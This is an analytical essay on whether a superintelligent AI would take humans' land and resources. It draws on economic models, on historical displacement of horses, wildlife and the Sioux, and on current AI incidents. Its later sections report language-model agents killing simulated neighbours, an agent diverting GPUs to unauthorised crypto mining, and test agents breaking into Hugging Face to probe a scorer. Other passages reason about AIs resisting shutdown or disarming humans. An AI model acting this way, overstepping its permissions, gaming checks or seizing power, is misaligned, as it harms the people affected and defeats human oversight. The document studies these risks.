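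If Freedonia could seize Sylvania's land without a fight, and the extra land let its workers do everything 5 per cent faster, it would save 1.3 hours. Trade saves it only one hour, so Freedonia would gain more by taking the land than by trading. Yudkowsky objects that the principle assumes both parties go on existing and compares trade only with leaving the other party alone, not with conquest.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains this in terms of ownership. Ricardo's countries own themselves and can refuse a bad deal. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still assign each country the work it did best, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what he wanted. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* likewise argues that trade doesn't make people safer if they aren't already safe from theft. In its example, a person can make a hundred cat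 videos a day, and the AI would try to seize that person's resources even with one chance in fifty thousand of success. The AI would accept such poor odds only if it lost very little by failing.

In an exchange reproduced in *Dos Capital*, Yudkowsky compares relying on property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. Laws could still restrain an AI for as long as people could enforce them.

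Even an AI that respected property might not pay people enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but that the wage for the job can be lower than people need. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

A rough calculation shows when people could no longer earn their food. If crops turn 1 per cent of sunlight into food, feeding one person takes about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels could turn the same sunlight into 2,500 watts of electricity. On Sharma's figures for 2026 chips, that would run 0.25 to 2.5 brains' worth of computing, depending on how much computing a brain does. So a human worker is not obviously a bad use of sunlight today. But if chips became as efficient as the brain, the same electricity would run 125 brains'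 worth of computing, and few people could do anything valuable enough to compete for the sunlight.

This matters only when energy is scarce. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* notes that even Smith, whom it answers, accepts that competition with AIs for a resource such as energy could leave people without work. People face that competition when resources run out. Before then, an AI with plenty of unused sunlight and too few machines might have good reason to pay people for simple work.

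A reader of the essay on horses doubts that human work would be worth anything. The reader asks at what price you should let a toddler cook $77 worth of ingredients, since checking the work and putting up with delays could take more effort than cooking. Another reader replies that the value of human work depends on what the AI would give up by doing the job itself. That is correct, but an AI that can copy itself onto new chips may give up very little. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects people to keep a provisional advantage in checking AI's work and deciding what it should aim for.

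### Thompson's models of a thief that thinks ahead

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, gives a more optimistic argument that does not require an AI to respect anyone's property. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he considers an AI that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. He starts with a world in which people can punish the AI, then removes their protections one at a time.

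When governments can still impose sanctions, the AI gets the most from unpunished theft, less from trade and the least from theft followed by punishment. People will punish theft only if they lose less by doing so than by putting up with it, so the AI trades when they would punish it and steals when they wouldn't.

Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never come back. A patient AI therefore takes only part of their zinc. He calls this a "market for theft". People can protect their labour and portable equipment by moving, but not their farmland or sunlight.

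In the third model, a single AI rules everyone and people have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country does better by taxing it than by looting it, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. An AI that takes everything in the first period gets S in that period and s in each later one, while an AI that taxes gets T in every period. Thompson assumes that S > T > s.

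The discount factor δ is the value of a unit of zinc next period compared with a unit now. Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, or T / (1 − δ). Stealing is worth S at first and s in every period after that. The AI therefore prefers to tax if

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the AI shows restraint if δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. If people have much more to steal, so that S = 100, δ must be at least 96/99, or about 0.97. Accumulated wealth therefore makes people a more tempting target, which only a very patient AI would leave alone.

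Thompson expects an AI with backups to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan. But growth can make even a perfectly patient AI act impatiently. If it can use zinc to expand an industry that doubles every year, a tonne now is worth two tonnes next year, which makes its effective discount factor 0.5. The last column of the table shows the fastest growth at which a patient AI would still choose to tax, assuming that each period lasts a year and that its tax revenue doesn't also grow.

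| S | T | s | Smallest δ for restraint | Fastest yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 50 per cent |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.86 | 17 per cent |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 3 per cent |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | None | None |

The world economy already grows at around 3.5 per cent a year, slightly above the highest rate at which restraint is possible in the third row. An AI-run industry would grow far faster.

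In the last row, the AI gets more after the theft than it would from taxes, so it has no reason to hold back, however patient it is. In Thompson's model, s is whatever discouraged people still produce, which is naturally smaller than T. But an AI that seized the land could put its own robots on it. Once those robots produced more than the people had paid in tax, the AI would do better to remove the people. Under this model, an AI would therefore have a reason to keep useful workers alive, but no such reason to spare people whose land is worth more than their work.

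Thompson answers that people would keep a comparative advantage. In a footnote, he suggests that an AI would rather use its computing power to plan interstellar engineering and leave zinc mining to humans. This argument is most plausible in the middle period, when the AI has more jobs than machines. Once it can build a robot for every mine, it no longer has to choose between planning and mining.

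His last model gives the AI only one chance to take anything. People respond by producing just enough zinc for themselves, since a surplus would attract theft. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so it may pay for zinc in advance. It does so if its discount factor for the wait is at least I / E, where E is its gain from the zinc when it arrives and I is its gain from ignoring people and looking elsewhere. With E = 4 and I = 3, the minimum discount factor is 0.75. If asteroid mining raised I to 3.9, the minimum would be about 0.98. If I rose above 4, the AI would never pay.

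In this model, an AI that ignores people leaves them poor but alive. This result depends on Thompson's assumption that the AI has better uses for its effort than seizing their few possessions. That assumption is reasonable in the middle period. Once other resources run out, the AI has no better use for its machines, and people's land and sunlight are no longer negligible compared with what else it could get.

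Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish or escape the AI and the AI is too impatient to hold back. The table suggests that impatience is not necessary if the AI can use what people hold better than they can.

He does discuss a self-sufficient AI that harms people only through side effects such as pollution, and suggests that people could pay it to stop. However, an AI that needs nothing from people has little reason to accept their payment. Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a blog post on an earlier version, welcomed the paper as a contribution to a literature in which no single paper settles the question. That seems fair, since the paper's conclusions follow from its ranking of the payoffs and it has no data to test that ranking.

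### An AI that fears its own sub-agents

Gans suggests a different reason for restraint, which belongs under C in the rule. An AI has to become powerful to seize resources, and it may have to build another AI to help it gain that power. It would then face the same problem with the new AI that people face with AI.

Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by setting up other AIs with narrower goals. He also assumes that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Suppose a paperclip-making AI switches on such a specialist. The specialist uses everything it gets to become more powerful still. Once it is stronger than the paperclip maker, it takes the paperclip maker's resources too, and no paperclips get made. The paperclip maker foresees this and never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research AIs, which have no power to take anything from it. Gans concludes that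 the paperclip maker would then get resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence could not make people worse off.

One objection is that the paperclip maker could tell the specialist to hand over its gains and stop. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain its job was finished. If it thought there was any chance that more power would be needed, it would keep gathering it and refuse to switch itself off.

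Gans concedes that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself and still keep its original goals, because it then has no need of a separate specialist. An AI might also copy itself, or learn how to give a new AI exactly the goals it wants. Since a superintelligence would be better than people at AI research, fear of its sub-agents would probably delay it more than stop it. Thompson's models assume that the AI can control any sub-agents it uses, so this problem does not arise in them.

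The argument is also weaker for an AI that is already stronger than humanity, because it wouldn't need to build a specialist to overpower anyone.

### Rival AIs and the value of being early

Fear of creating a rival is no reason for restraint if rivals already exist. Competition also makes resources acquired early much more valuable. Suppose two AIs each have an industry as large as humanity's, and each will keep whatever share of the solar system it holds when the free resources run out. If neither attacks people, each ends up with half. If one seizes everything people have built, its industry doubles and it ends up with two-thirds. That gain, a sixth of the solar system, is nearly a billion times the share a single AI loses by waiting a year.

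If both AIs try it and split what people had, each is back to half and humanity has lost everything. Both would have done almost as well by leaving people alone, but neither could safely do so unless it trusted the other to do the same.

Faster growth makes small leads more important. If industry doubles every month, an AI that is six months ahead has 64 times as much industry as its rival and would end up with more than 98 per cent of the total. *How to make the future better* warns that one country or company could use a temporary lead to seize unclaimed resources in the solar system and make its superiority permanent. Forethought lists several advantages of moving first, including access to scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from mistakes and the use of material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. According to a comment under *3 stages of competition for the long term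 future*, whoever starts a Dyson swarm first has a good chance of gaining a decisive advantage, unless AI development has already decided the contest on Earth.

If the contest depends on space, AIs would have a reason to leave the Earth quickly, which might ease some of the pressure on land. But at first they would need launch sites, factories and power stations on Earth, and a rival might get to those first.

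This competition can become more violent when the sides care more about the future. *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two equal sides that compete for a prize in every period and can't make a binding agreement to disarm. Each side can share the prize peacefully and keep paying for weapons, or start a war that eliminates the loser. A war destroys part of one period's prize, but the winner never has to pay for weapons again.

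Let Y be the prize, e what each side spends on weapons and d the share of the prize that a war destroys. In peace, each side gets half the prize every period. War gives it a half chance of the whole prize from then on, which has the same average value. So war is better on average if the future saving on weapons is greater than the immediate damage:

e × δ / (1 − δ) > dY / 2

With Y = 10, e = 1 and d = 0.5, war is worth more than peace to each side when δ is above 0.71. At δ = 0.5, peace is worth 8 to each side and war is worth 6.5. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 40 and war is worth 46.5.

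McBride and Skaperdas tested the idea in a laboratory, where people chose between a certain payoff from a settlement and an uncertain one from conflict. They chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. This is evidence about people playing for small stakes, but the logic doesn't depend on who is playing. In an earlier model from *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996), the waste from conflict also increases with the potential growth rate of resources, which would be extremely high for an AI-run industry.

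Thompson warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could backfire, since a short-sighted AI has less reason to spare the people it taxes. The war model implies the opposite. Both can be right, because patience makes an AI gentler toward people who produce something it wants and can't threaten it, but more dangerous to any rival it could eliminate. The AI's goal also matters. An AI with diminishing returns from resources might refuse to risk half the solar system on a coin toss, while one that valued each unit equally would accept any gamble that left it with more on average.

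The political scientist Tingley has studied what happens when one side expects to become weaker. The other side can't credibly promise not to exploit its future strength, so the more the weakening side values the future, the more reason it has to fight now. People facing a fast-growing AI would be the weakening side, with reason to try to shut it down while they still could. An AI that expected this would have reason to disarm or kill them first, even if it had no use for their land.

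## What happened to animals and peoples displaced by a stronger party

Nobody has watched a superintelligence expand, so people who argue about what one would do often point to how humans have treated animals and weaker peoples. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell after the car arrived, and to cows, which people keep partly because they can't yet turn the same material into anything more useful. Historical data support some of these comparisons better than others.

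### Horses after the car and the tractor

When canals were introduced, total demand for horses grew or at least held steady because cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Some observers had predicted that canals would leave many horses without work, since a horse can pull about fifty times as much cargo in a canal boat as in a cart. Engines later reduced demand for horses because they did the pulling themselves.

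Cars and trucks mainly affected horses in towns. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) reports that the number of horses living off farms in the United States fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. But off-farm horses made up only about one in eight of the country's horses and mules in 1910, when more than 24 million lived on farms, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

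The tractor therefore did more damage than the car. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 (Olmstead and Rhode) and had fallen to under 3.4 million by 1958 (Csorba, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, 1959). From 1920 to 1954, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

Farmers seem to have reduced horse numbers mostly by breeding fewer. The total peaked in 1918, but the number of horses aged three and over kept rising until 1923, so the number of younger ones must have fallen over those years. Farmers kept using the horses they had and bought tractors instead of raising replacements.

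Slaughter for material became more important later, after horses had lost most of their work. By Csorba's figures, inspected plants killed about 3.4 million horses and mules for animal food between 1940 and 1958, mostly for dogs and cats. That is just under a third of the fall in the farm population. The yearly share rose from 6 per cent in 1940 to 49 per cent in 1956. The true share of deaths is uncertain, because these figures leave out uninspected plants and the foals born each year.

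Horses also took up a lot of land. A grown farm horse ate the crops from about three acres. In 1915, feeding horses and mules took 93 million acres and about 27 per cent of everything American farmers harvested. By 1960 it took only 5 million acres, and farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. People would face the same kind of competition for land if an AI could earn more from solar panels than from crops.

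The decline in horses took about forty years, which is longer than most horses live. An AI-run industry starting at humanity's present size and doubling every year would need all the Earth's land in less than nine years. Waiting for people to have fewer children wouldn't free the land in time, and people, unlike horses, don't need an owner's permission to have children. So the horse analogy fits people slowly losing their income better than it fits the fast growth in the models.

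Soares says the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around, which is consistent with US figures. A 1999 survey that Olmstead and Rhode cite found 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States, a little under a fifth of the peak. In 1956, farmers already used about 15 per cent of their horses and mules only for riding or not at all.

People's affection for horses saved the species, but owners decide how many to keep based partly on what they can afford. *Pasture Prime*, an analysis by the farm lender Farmer Mac, attributes part of a recent decline in the horse industry to the rising price of feed, hoof care and vet visits.

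### Cattle and ants

Cattle have done better than horses, at least by weight. They make up 38 per cent of the mass of all living mammals, slightly more than humans at 36 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). People keep this many cattle for meat and milk, so cattle too are used as material, on an enormous scale. Soares expects their numbers to fall sharply if laboratories learn to grow meat. The decline in horses once farmers had something better gives his prediction some support.

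Soares wrote his post partly in response to an essay called *We Don't Trade With Ants*. A builder who pours concrete over an ant nest has nothing against ants and doesn't want their bodies. Ants are therefore a good example of displacement by someone indifferent, but a poor guide to how many humans would survive it. Ants remain extremely numerous because they breed fast and can live in the cracks of a pavement, while people need farmland and a narrow range of temperatures. People can also offer an AI a deal, which ants can't do with a builder.

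### Wild animals on land and at sea

The best evidence on displacement comes from wild species. In 2019, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for governments, ranked the causes of their decline. According to a European Commission summary, changes in land use have done the most harm on land and in fresh water since 1970, followed by direct exploitation such as hunting and logging. At sea, direct exploitation, mainly fishing, has done the most harm.

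Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) describe the evidence behind the ranking in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*. They screened about 45,000 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two causes of decline, so that a cause couldn't rank highly just because scientists had studied it more. They recorded which cause did more harm in each comparison. On land, land-use change ranked above exploitation by a statistically significant margin.

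Land-use change in this study mostly means the spread and intensification of farming, so it counts as displacement. Pollution and climate change also count as displacement, because they spoil the places where animals live. Direct exploitation counts as use as material. On land, then, wild species have suffered more from displacement than from use as material.

The ranking is less firm than it looks. With land and sea combined, land-use change was not significantly ahead. Exploitation came first in Africa and the Americas, though the differences between regions could be due to chance. Nearly 30 per cent of the individual comparisons went against the overall order. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people there ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, more than half the estimated weight of all the mammals in the region's forests in 2000. The ranking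 also leaves out farm animals, and counting their slaughter as harm would put use as material far ahead.

Land and sea probably differ because farmers want the ground and clear whatever lives on it, while fishing crews want the fish themselves. An AI would be more like a farmer, because people's land would be far more useful to it than their bodies.

Our World in Data also gives estimates of how the total weight of land mammals has changed. The last row of the table comes from applying the site's percentages to its present total of 1,100 million tonnes.

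| Time | Wild land mammals (million tonnes) | Humans, livestock and pets (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | Almost none |
| 10,000 years ago | 90 | Almost none |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Today | About 20 | About 1,050 |

Wild mammals, including whales and seals, now make up only 5 per cent of total mammal weight. The older figures are rough, and scientists dispute even the modern one. Critics who extrapolated from local population densities got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, who produced the modern estimate, answer in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that about 85 per cent of this weight comes from ten species and that the method gives implausibly large populations. Even adding all 55 million tonnes to their estimate would raise wild mammals' share to only about 10 per cent.

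These figures are evidence that a growing supply of resources does not necessarily leave more for everyone. Humans raised the total weight of mammals about ninefold with fossil fuels, fertiliser and better crops, but the weight of wild land mammals fell by more than four-fifths because people still gained from clearing more forest. Deer and boars make up almost half of the remaining weight of wild land mammals, according to Our World in Data, and both cope well near farms.

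### The Black Hills

Humans have also displaced other humans. In the Black Hills of South Dakota, the United States quickly abandoned its restraint when the land became more valuable. In 1868, after a war in which the Sioux chief Red Cloud fought to keep settlers out, the United States agreed to the Fort Laramie Treaty. It reserved a large territory, including the Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. Giving up any of it required the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men.

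The U.S. Supreme Court recounted what happened next in a 1980 ruling. In the summer of 1874, Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led close to a thousand soldiers and wagon drivers into the Black Hills and confirmed that they held gold. Newspapers reported the find, and prospectors followed. At first the Army enforced the treaty with the Sioux by threatening trespassers and occasionally using force. The government offered $6 million for the hills, but the Sioux, who knew about the gold, wanted at least $70 million. In November 1875, President Grant secretly decided that the Army would stop resisting the miners.

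That winter the government ordered Sioux hunters back to the reservation by a date they couldn't meet, then sent the Army after them. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but those who later surrendered lost their weapons and horses and came to depend on government food. In August Congress voted to stop the food unless the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed an agreement to do so, and, according to Plains Humanities, they signed under military duress. In February 1877 Congress took the hills and other land anyway, about seven million acres in all.

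This fits the rule that a stronger party takes a holding once it is worth more than the trouble of taking it and the benefit of leaving it combined. Gold raised the value of the land in 1874, and disarming the Sioux in 1876 made it easier to take. The government wanted the land and had no use for the people, and it promised to keep feeding them for as long as they needed it. Greenblatt's scenario ends similarly, with an AI moving people into shelters and then doing what it likes with the planet.

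The pressure on the treaty came from private prospectors. The government held them back at first, then let them through. An AI that wanted to spare people's land might likewise have to restrain other AIs that didn't.

In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of $17.1 million, the value of the Black Hills in 1877, plus interest, but it did not return the land. In an introduction to Blackmun's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, Jace Weaver writes that the Sioux still refuse the money, which has grown to more than $2 billion.

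Gold explains the timing of this seizure better than it explains the dispossession of Native Americans in general. Once there were enough farmers, ordinary farmland was also valuable enough to take. In 1889 Congress opened another large part of the Sioux reservation to settlers, most of whom wanted to farm it.

### Where restraint has lasted

Protection has worked better in some places. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* compares the medium-sized and large mammals that could once have lived at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those that live there now. Their average combined weight per site fell by 77 per cent, from 390 kg to 90 kg. The sites with the most mammals left clearly coincided with protected areas.

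Legal protection probably helped. But governments often put parks on land that is too dry, steep or remote to farm well, so the animals there might have done better than average even without legal protection.

Isolated peoples are a closer parallel to humans facing an AI. India claims North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, but the Sentinelese who live there reject contact with outsiders, and Indian law forbids anyone to visit. When islanders killed an American missionary who landed there in 2018, India did not send in troops or put anyone from the island on trial. Many people sympathise with the Sentinelese and fear that visitors would infect them. The island is also small and forested, and has nothing that outsiders badly want.

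The law has protected peoples less well where outsiders want something on their land. Brazil legally recognises part of the Amazon as Yanomami territory, but gold miners have repeatedly invaded it.

Low land value, law and sentiment have all helped to restrain stronger parties, but an AI's expansion would weaken the first two. Low value would protect people's land only until the AI ran out of other resources. Laws protect parks and islands because a state is stronger than the poachers and miners who break them, but there might be nobody strong enough to enforce laws against the AI. People would then depend on the AI caring about them in some way.

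### How far the comparison with AI holds

Humans are the stronger party in all these cases, so the cases are much better evidence about humans than about powerful agents in general. Humans took so much land because they need food, as did the animals and peoples they displaced. An AI could get its power and material in space, so leaving the Earth alone might be much easier for it than leaving a forest alone is for a farmer. But an AI could also do without breathable air and a stable climate, so it would lack a reason that farmers have to limit the damage they do.

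Wild mammals have declined even though many humans care about animals. An AI might not care about people at all, or it might learn from human writing to care about them more than most farmers care about wildlife. People can also try to influence what an AI wants, since they design it, while horses had no part in designing their owners.

How much the stronger party had to give up to spare the weaker one varies enormously between these cases. Feeding horses took about 27 per cent of the American harvest. The land that Congress took from the Sioux in 1877 was less than half of one per cent of the country, but Congress took it anyway. An AI with a finished Dyson swarm would give up only about half a billionth of its sunlight by leaving the Earth's share alone. None of these cases involves so small a sacrifice, though North Sentinel Island comes nearest. The island is about one part in 50,000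 of India's land, and India has left it alone, which is mildly encouraging for Christiano's view that a slight concern for people could be enough. An AI whose industry was still confined to the Earth would be much more like the American farmer, because people would occupy a large share of the land it could use.

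## What current AI systems and the AI industry do about resources

Today's AI systems can't take over farmland or block the Sun, but researchers can watch what they do when food runs out in a small simulated world. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) did this with agents run by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its world is based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple creatures compete for food on a grid.

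Each agent has a store of energy. Moving one square uses 2 units, standing still uses 1, and reaching a square with food adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also send messages, give energy away, spend 150 units to produce an offspring, or attack a neighbour, which kills it and gives its energy to the attacker. The instructions explain these rules but don't set a goal.

### What the agents did when food ran out

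In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, agents run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had plenty of food and could not attack each other. They multiplied exponentially for 200 steps without being told to. When Masumori and Ikegami then allowed attacks and capped the population at 60, agents run by two of the models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes killed others even though food remained on the grid.

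The models also differed in what they did once they had enough. GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed on the food patches, as an agent with a satiable goal would. GPT-4o agents kept exploring, but exploring uses up energy, so this isn't necessarily a sign of greed.

In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could give it up to 20 more.

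| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when told it was a game | Trials with sharing, not told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami's results don't clearly support their claim that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died.

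The test was also very small. The paper's reported averages and spreads match six trials per model, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six when told it was a player in a simulation game. If that extra sentence made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is also doubtful because the paper's text gives the opposite of its table.

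The instructions could explain much of the violence. Masumori and Ikegami told each agent that it could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and asked it at every step to describe its thoughts and feelings. A model trained on many survival stories might respond by continuing the story. Milder wording, such as "attack" alone, produced similar behaviour, so the word "kill" was probably not responsible. But every version still listed attacking as an option and stated the reward for it.

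Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when it was told that the situation was a game. GPT-4o could equally be acting out whatever kind of scene the prompt suggests, and the one added sentence about a game may have suggested a friendlier one. Masumori and Ikegami believe the models absorbed survival reasoning from human writing, which is compatible with both explanations.

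In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone that would soon kill anyone who entered. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of the trials, compared with all of them when the path was safe. This is weaker evidence of a survival instinct than it seems, because an agent has to stay alive to fetch the treasure. The models that always obeyed got only about half as far as they did on the safe path.

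*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) describes an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which groups of language-model agents shared a resource such as the fish in a lake. Most of the models overfished until the stock collapsed. The agents all lost their food without having to attack one another, so GovSim is closer to displacement, while the killings in the Sugarscape world are closer to use as material.

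The Sugarscape result weakens one argument against the theorems on resource acquisition. Thorstad was reassured by GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours in order to cure cancer, but a version of the same model killed its neighbour in five trials out of six. Although the neighbour was only a simulated character, a model's answer to a moral question evidently poorly predicts what it does when given a list of moves. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and companies have since released much more capable ones, which might behave better or worse.

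### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an AI agent that took real resources without anyone suggesting it. The agent, called ROME, is built for programming and is small next to the leading models. It has 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*.

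The team was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score. A firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computers to earn digital money. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred across training runs, always while the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself.

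The team reports that ROME diverted graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in AI, from its own training to cryptocurrency mining. It also made an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

All of this rests on the team's own account, which doesn't say how many processors were used, for how long, or how much money was earned. Press reports don't independently verify the account, and they differ from the paper in places. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports only an attempt and says ROME was stopped after the alarms, while the paper describes processors being used for mining and violations that recurred over several runs. The basic story is more believable because the team had little to gain from embarrassing itself, but the team also used the incident to introduce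 its work on safety training.

Nobody knows why ROME did it. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools during reinforcement learning, and Semafor connects them with the theory that AIs will seek resources whatever their goals. That theory fits the incident badly, because ROME had no obvious use for money and the mining took computing power away from its training. Criminals often run mining software on other people's servers, so ROME may have learned the pattern from text and code about such attacks and repeated it by accident. Or it may have come across a malicious program or instruction while working, though the logs make an ordinary break-in unlikely.

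ROME is therefore better evidence that training can produce theft nobody asked for than that AI systems want resources. Unlike an agent that wants more computing power, one that copies a pattern has no reason to expand its mining until it fills the planet. The team responded by creating training examples in which an agent faces similar temptations and finishes its task safely.

The motive was different again in a much larger incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. They were not trying to stockpile energy or processors. But the incident shows that an agent may break into someone else's systems to complete a narrow task,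 and similar agents might take computing power if a task called for more of it.

Each of these systems was doing a short task or playing a short game, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would want in the long run. A superintelligence might be trained very differently, and it could also think about its goals and change itself. But the incidents are evidence that an AI may take more than its instructions allow.

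### Data centres on Earth

So far, people are responsible for nearly all the growth in the resources that AI uses. Gurses estimates that the world's data centres used 55 billion watts in 2025, and their use has recently grown by 15 per cent a year. According to an Epoch AI ranking, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, at about 946 million watts. That is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and nearly 2 per cent of what all data centres used in 2025.

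Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of the world's electricity in 2024 at 1.5 per cent, though the data they cite appear to cover data centres of every kind, which also run websites and business software. They project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. Their own growth rates imply a later date. If AI's use grows at 15 per cent a year and the rest at 2.9 per cent, the time until the two are equal is

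ln(98.5 / 1.5) / (0.15 − 0.029) ≈ 35 years

which would be around 2059. Their date is roughly right only if the rest of the world's electricity use stops growing.

People who live near data centres have started to resist them. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that communities object to the noise and the higher demand for electricity and water, and that American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres in the 2026 midterm elections. Because companies obey the law, these voters have increased the trouble a builder has to go to, which is C in the economic rule for taking what people hold.

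### A million satellites

One way to avoid such restrictions is to build in space. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". The application therefore names the end point of this scenario as an aim. The same sentence, which Fortune (2026) prints in full, also promises AI applications for billions of people.

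The FCC approved SpaceX's million-satellite plan with conditions on 25 November 2026. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, but the approval sets four, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040, or it loses the authorisation. Going from 500,000 to a million in two years would mean adding almost 700 satellites a day. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds are in orbit now, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*.

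SpaceX told investors that it expects to begin launching as early as 2028. But the approval mostly covers backup radio links, and the company must still submit a final plan for avoiding debris before it can use orbits above 600 km.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, warned in April 2026 that orbital data centres would face collisions and have trouble shedding heat. Astronomers fear that one collision could lead to others, as Lacki calculates would happen in a neglected Dyson swarm. The business case depends partly on Starship, SpaceX's new reusable rocket, making launches much cheaper. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) calls the plan "ambitious yet unproven".

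Some of the critics and supporters have money at stake. Amazon, which called the proposal a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", is building a rival satellite network. Blue Origin, Smith's employer, has applied to build its own orbital data centres. The consultancy Forrester's *SpaceX's Million‑Satellite Ambition* notes that the application coincided with news of a merger between SpaceX and the AI company xAI, ahead of a possible share sale, and interprets the application partly as a pitch to investors.

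Each satellite would generate up to 250,000 watts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million of them would produce at most 2.5 × 10¹¹ watts, or about four and a half times what the world's data centres used in 2025. On Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, that would raise humanity's rating of about 0.73 by 0.0006.

The satellites would have almost no effect on the Earth's sunlight. Each satellite needs about 735 square metres of solar panels if the panels convert a quarter of the light into electricity. Even if all million satellites were always between the Earth and the Sun, they would block only about six millionths of the Earth's sunlight. Blocking 1 per cent would take at least 1,700 times as many.

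### How far the industry is from using the Sun

The table starts from the 55 billion watts that data centres used in 2025. The third column shows how many times that figure would have to double to reach each level.

| Level of power | Watts | Doublings | Time at 15 per cent a year | Time if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million SpaceX satellites at peak | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 | 10 years | 2 years |
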